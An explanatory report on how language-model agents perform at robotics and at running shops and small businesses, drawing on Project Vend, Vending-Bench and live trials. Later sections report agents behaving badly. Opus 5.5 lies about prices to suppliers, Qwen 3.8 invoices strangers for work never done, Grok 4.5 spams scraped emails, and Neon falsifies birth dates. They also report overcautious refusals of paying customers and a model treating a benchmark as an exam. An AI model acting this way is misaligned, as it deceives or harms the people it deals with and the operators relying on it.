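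Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot dog. Some of the online advice for this task was wrong, and the team without Claude believed some of it and rejected the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint. Deciding which instructions to trust takes judgement, which mattered more here than physical skill. However, there was only one team of each kind, so the result could depend heavily on who was on each team.

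The people on the team with Claude made the most dangerous plan of the day. They told their robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the dog in time.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model that helped the team, could not connect to the robot dog on its own. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instructions and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. Anthropic had made no special effort to improve the model at robotics.

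Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot dog behind the ball and into position to knock it back, but the dog then pushed the ball with too little control. The plan seems good and the execution poor, but the two are hard to separate because Opus 4.7 also wrote the control program. A better program would have tracked the ball and adjusted the next push.

The volunteers hadn't managed to program this either, although with some practice they could move the ball to its target using a hand-held controller. This fits the view that some physical knowledge never gets into text. But a researcher with more robotics experience did write a working program, so the result doesn't show that only a body can supply that knowledge. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably write one too, with more time and supporting software.

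### How a language model becomes a robot controller

Many robots now use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, including spreading peanut butter and using a key. Its robots had cameras but no sense of touch.

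Developers typically build such a controller in stages:

1. They start with a language model that has already learned from both text and images.
2. People operate a robot by remote control, often hundreds of times for one task, while software records the images, the instruction and the movements.
3. Further training teaches the model to produce the recorded movements from the images and the instruction.

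To control a robot, a language model needs some way to produce movements. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) explains that the model OpenVLA divides each part of a movement into small steps and gives each step a token. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm either way and there are 100 steps, each token stands for a millimetre. OpenVLA then predicts the next movement the same way it would predict the next word. Another model, π0, adds a separate network that produces smooth movements directly.

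A simpler method is to have a small extra network read the movement from the language model's internal state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, did this in order to compare many models fairly. Their training reduces, in slightly simplified form,

$$\frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{B} \left( \lVert a^{\text{pos}} - \hat{a}^{\text{pos}} \rVert^2 + \text{BCE}(a^{\text{end}}, \hat{a}^{\text{end}}) \right)$$

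where $B$ is a batch of recorded examples, $a^{\text{pos}}$ is the change of position the model proposes and $\hat{a}^{\text{pos}}$ is the one the person made. The second term is a penalty for getting the state of the gripper wrong, such as open instead of closed. Nothing in this formula measures whether the movement was a good idea, so the robot learns to copy whatever the person did.

Holson told Scientific American that listing the steps for making tea is easy for a robot, but picking up the teapot and filling it is hard. Holson also warned that a robot that folds one sock might fail with another sock, a different table or different lighting. Such failures are very weak evidence about judgement, because the plan for folding a sock doesn't depend on the lighting.

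### What the earlier training contributes

Researchers can measure the value of the first stage by leaving it out. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the same robot controller on the same robot data. One version started with random numbers, one with a model already trained on text and images, and one with that model after extra training on questions about planning and reasoning. The table gives their success rates in simulation.

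| | Long tasks at a table | Picking up and stacking | Humanoid household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 66.6% | 19.4% | 20.3% |
| Trained on text and images | 92.4% | 45.8% | 49.5% |
| With extra planning questions | 95.2% | 37.8% | 47.5% |

Training on text and images clearly helps a robot learn to move. The extra planning questions helped only with the long tasks, where the order of steps matters most, and made the robot worse at picking things up and stacking them. One would expect this if planning and motor control are largely separate skills.

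The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from language, because the pretrained model had learned from both text and pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that adjusting the part that processes images was essential for good control, while adjusting the language part mattered less. They also found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it would control a robot. But *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that stronger models generally made better controllers. The results may differ because *StarVLA-α* mostly compared successive versions of the Qwen model, whereas Zhang and colleagues also compared quite different model families.

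Some robot controllers hardly use their instructions. *LangForce* (2026) describes a controller that succeeded at 47.8% of household tasks with instructions and 44.6% when trained and tested without them. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the image was usually enough to identify the task. To remove that cue, *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) kept the objects on a table in the same places and changed only the instruction. Models that succeed more than 95% of the time on standard tests largely ignored the change. Extra training raised success on such instructions from 0% to 90% for a single task, but only to 28% when the model had to learn many tasks.

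*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports a similar weakness with instructions about how to do something, such as holding a cup by its handle. The models didn't reliably change their movements, probably because the training data uses language mainly to label the task, so the robot can succeed without learning what the other words mean. A robot that ignores "gently" may still contain a language model that could explain why gentleness matters. Its clumsiness would then be evidence about the robot training, not about what the model learned from text.

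Training can also force a controller to use words. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a training stage without pictures, in which the model has to predict movements from the instruction and the robot's position. This made the controller more robust when its camera images later became unreliable. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) has a similar stage. Both use it because a model with pictures tends to rely on them instead of learning what the words imply. But both methods need recorded movements, so the robot isn't learning to act from language alone.

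How much robot data a controller needs before training on a task depends on the task. In *UniWAM* (2026), training first on general robot recordings raised average success from 46.2% to 67.5%, while adding questions about images to those recordings made almost no difference. By contrast, *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) reports that a model without earlier robot training reached 60% when moving chess pieces with a robot arm, the same as a model with that training. The model without it learned from 10,000 demonstrations of the task, which may have made the earlier training unnecessary.

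### What learned world models can do

LeCun's alternative has produced some promising but narrow results. LeWorldModel, a small system that uses this approach, makes much larger prediction errors when something physically impossible happens, such as an object teleporting. French Tech Journal reports that the model matches or beats systems built on pretrained image networks at some simple control tasks, but trails them in complex three-dimensional scenes.

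This is good evidence that a network can learn some basic physics without words. It is still far from a household robot, and even further from one that can tell when to wait for someone to take the butter. FutureSearch notes that LeCun's company has so far published papers but no models, and that he hopes for industrial use in 2027.

World models can also work alongside language. UniWAM, which joins a world model to a robot controller, did better when its training included language about the physical task. Average success rose to 51.7% with this language and to 71.3% with pretraining added. The language also seems to have helped the system apply to robots what it learned from recordings of people. One possible explanation, which Lupyan et al. would give, is that people use the same word for pouring whether a hand or a metal gripper does it, even though the two look quite different.

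## Observation of agents doing real work with tools

Running a small shop takes judgement about what to stock, what to charge and which customers to believe, but almost none of the motor skill that robots lack if someone else does the physical work. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents by letting them run businesses, put a language model in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

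### Tungsten cubes and a six-pack of Irn-Bru

Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers roughly the first month of a shop run by Claude Sonnet 3.7 under the name Claudius. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web, ordered from wholesalers, kept notes and chatted with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also played the wholesalers, without telling Claudius.

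Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two. It also refused to help with anything harmful, though employees tried to make it misbehave. But the shop lost money. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others then wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply because Claudius bought a lot of cubes to sell at a loss. Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and gave discounts to people who pressed for them.

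Claudius sold cubes below cost partly because it lacked information, which a tool can supply. Missing information hardly explains its response to a customer who offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online at $15 for six. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It could have looked up the price, but even without it, a shopkeeper should see that $100 for six soft drinks is a good offer.

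Around 1 April, Claudius began to write as if it were a person. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know why. One possibility is that nearly everything written about shopkeepers is about people with bodies, so a model trained on that text easily starts writing as if it had a body too. Claudius's instructions described it as a digital agent, so it could have avoided this mistake without having a body.

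### What better tools fixed

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes what happened after Claudius got better tools. These included a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before it ordered anything. Anthropic told it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

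Anthropic considers the checking procedure one of the most effective changes. The first Claudius could also search the web but priced the cubes without doing so, which suggests that both the new tools and the instruction to look things up mattered. Some of what looks like poor judgement may therefore be a failure to check.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the second phase also used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Customers' behaviour changed too, as employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. Nobody ran a similar fridge with a human shopkeeper, so we can't know how much a person would have made. The scale was also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, six models and a little over $14,000 in total sales.

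### Customers who wanted something for nothing

Better tools did much less to stop Claudius being gullible. Anthropic gave it a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full price of an item, whereas a discount costs only part of it.

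Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots. The studies of social norms also found that models tended to make the same mistakes. The checking procedure probably worked better than the manager because it brought in information from outside the model.

Several incidents show the two agents trusting people too readily or acting without thinking. An employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either. Claudius's response to a report of shoplifting is harder to excuse. It proposed messaging the thieves, whom nobody had identified, and then offered the person who reported them a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.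 In a vote on the manager's name, Claudius accepted one employee's unsupported claim that a whole department had voted the same way, and it ended up announcing that another employee had become chief executive.

Outsiders got similar results. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a trial at the Wall Street Journal in which the agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke. The customers there were trying to trick the shopkeeper, as were many at Anthropic. An ordinary shop would face fewer such attempts, but it would still face some, possibly from people who weren't joking.

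Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers the way a friend would. If so, the failures reflect this later training more than the limits of what models can learn from text. Text contains many warnings about customers who ask for too much, and Claudius could surely have explained why a shop shouldn't give away its stock. Cheung and colleagues also attributed the bias towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas to later training.

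### Feedback that was available but not heeded

An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius replied, "You make an excellent point!" and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. When someone else pointed out that it was charging $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, Claudius didn't change its plans. In both cases the feedback was correct, specific and in plain English, about as clear as a tool result could be.

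Forgetting may explain the discounts, because the shop's full history was too long for Claudius to read at once and it had to rely on notes. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the Coke Zero incident, because Claudius didn't act on the advice even at first.

A later trial shows forgetting more clearly. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to run it. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, hired the staff and manages them by phone, email and security camera.

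*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision before carrying it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Patience with a struggling employee can be good judgement, but Luna was not deliberately making an exception to its policy.

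Luna also mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and keeps asking a clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anyone might make that mistake once from a photo, but repeating it suggests that the correction never reached Luna or didn't last. Carson sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off.

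Feedback also helps only if the model gives it enough weight. In September 2026, Anthropic found that models in security tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

### A year in a simulated shop

Unlike the real shops, a simulation lets different models run the same business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, and pays $2 a day for the site. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

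The scores below are from September 2026 and include those for the newer models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| | Average balance after a year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, around four times the best model's result. This is an estimate of what is possible, and an ordinary person might do far worse.

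The ranking is quite different from the one on Humanity's Last Exam. With tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on that exam, but it made about a third as much money in the simulated shop. According to Andon Labs, the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices, by bargaining or finding better suppliers.

Models can make mistakes by trusting too much or too little. GPT-5.1, an older model, paid a supplier before settling the details of the order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports the opposite problem with Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th in November. The model recalled reading the paper about the test, and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, as the test does include such setbacks, but it still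 had to deal with them as a shopkeeper would. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

Some of the worst conduct involved no factual or arithmetic error. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was reading or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its old supplier had charged those lower amounts. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the false price.

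More tools wouldn't fix this, because Opus 5.5 had the right figures and used them to deceive. People bluff over prices too, and the instructions said that only the final bank balance would count, so the behaviour may be human-like without being good. Deception also wasn't necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra made the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

### Real customers and real money

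In the simulation, a formula determines how many people buy a drink at a given price. A real business has to find something people want, which has proved much harder. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial that began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a browser, email and web hosting. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required delivery within 24 hours.

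All 15 businesses lost money, as the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* confirm.

| | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A model that did nothing would have beaten it, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a model was prudent or timid. Fable, which sold energy reports to builders and printed programmes for funerals, may have been the most sensible of the three.

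Fable took in about $698 and lost about $1,013, so it must have spent roughly $1,711. Faisal reports that 1.7% of people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable would have made about 26 sales and taken in around $1,640, slightly less than it spent. Many new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence of bad judgement. The comparison of sales per click is more informative, though it relies on only 11 sales and a general figure for other businesses.

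The models also differed in how they treated rules. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to enter one because it would be a false statement about identity.

A separate trial with fewer restrictions went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and the researchers immediately cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Another agent chose to stay idle for more than 40 hours.

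The agent that sent the invoices had the facts and calculations it needed. Almost any current model would say, if asked, that billing strangers for work nobody did is unacceptable. Häggström warned about this gap between knowing a norm and following it. The agent's instructions may have contributed, since they rewarded only making money and apparently didn't forbid unsolicited messages.

Luna's shop has made sales but no profit. When it opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. About five months later, an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found little worth buying and only $60,000 left of the original $100,000. If the monthly rent of $7,500 comes out of that money, five months' rent would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 loss, under a lease that people signed. But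 Luna chose the stock, and a sensible shopkeeper would have changed it.

Most of what is known about these trials comes from companies with an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the model that ran the fridge. Andon Labs now offers its software to other businesses, though it admits that those already using it lose money, as *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026) reports. The companies' accounts of failure are more convincing than their optimism about the future, but funny failures may be overreported because they attract more attention than a month of competent restocking.

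### What people do when they steer

Agents that write code get better feedback than shopkeepers, because tests can show within seconds that a program doesn't work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

The model's own judgement may have been at fault in far fewer than 88% of changes. An engineer might tell the model which of two features users prefer, mention a plan nobody has written down, or point out a serious mistake, and only the last would clearly show poor judgement by the model. A single sentence of guidance and a complete rewrite would presumably both count towards the 88%.

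The reports on the shop trials describe individual interventions, which give some idea of what steering involves. Someone told Claudius and Cash about the onion law, someone else told Claudius that its wage offer was too low, and Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own policy. The agents could have found all of this by searching the web or their own notes. People mostly gave them a reason to stop and check. If steering models that write code is similar, the models need less help finding answers than noticing when to look for them. But a few memorable incidents in shops are a poor sample of what thousands of engineers do.
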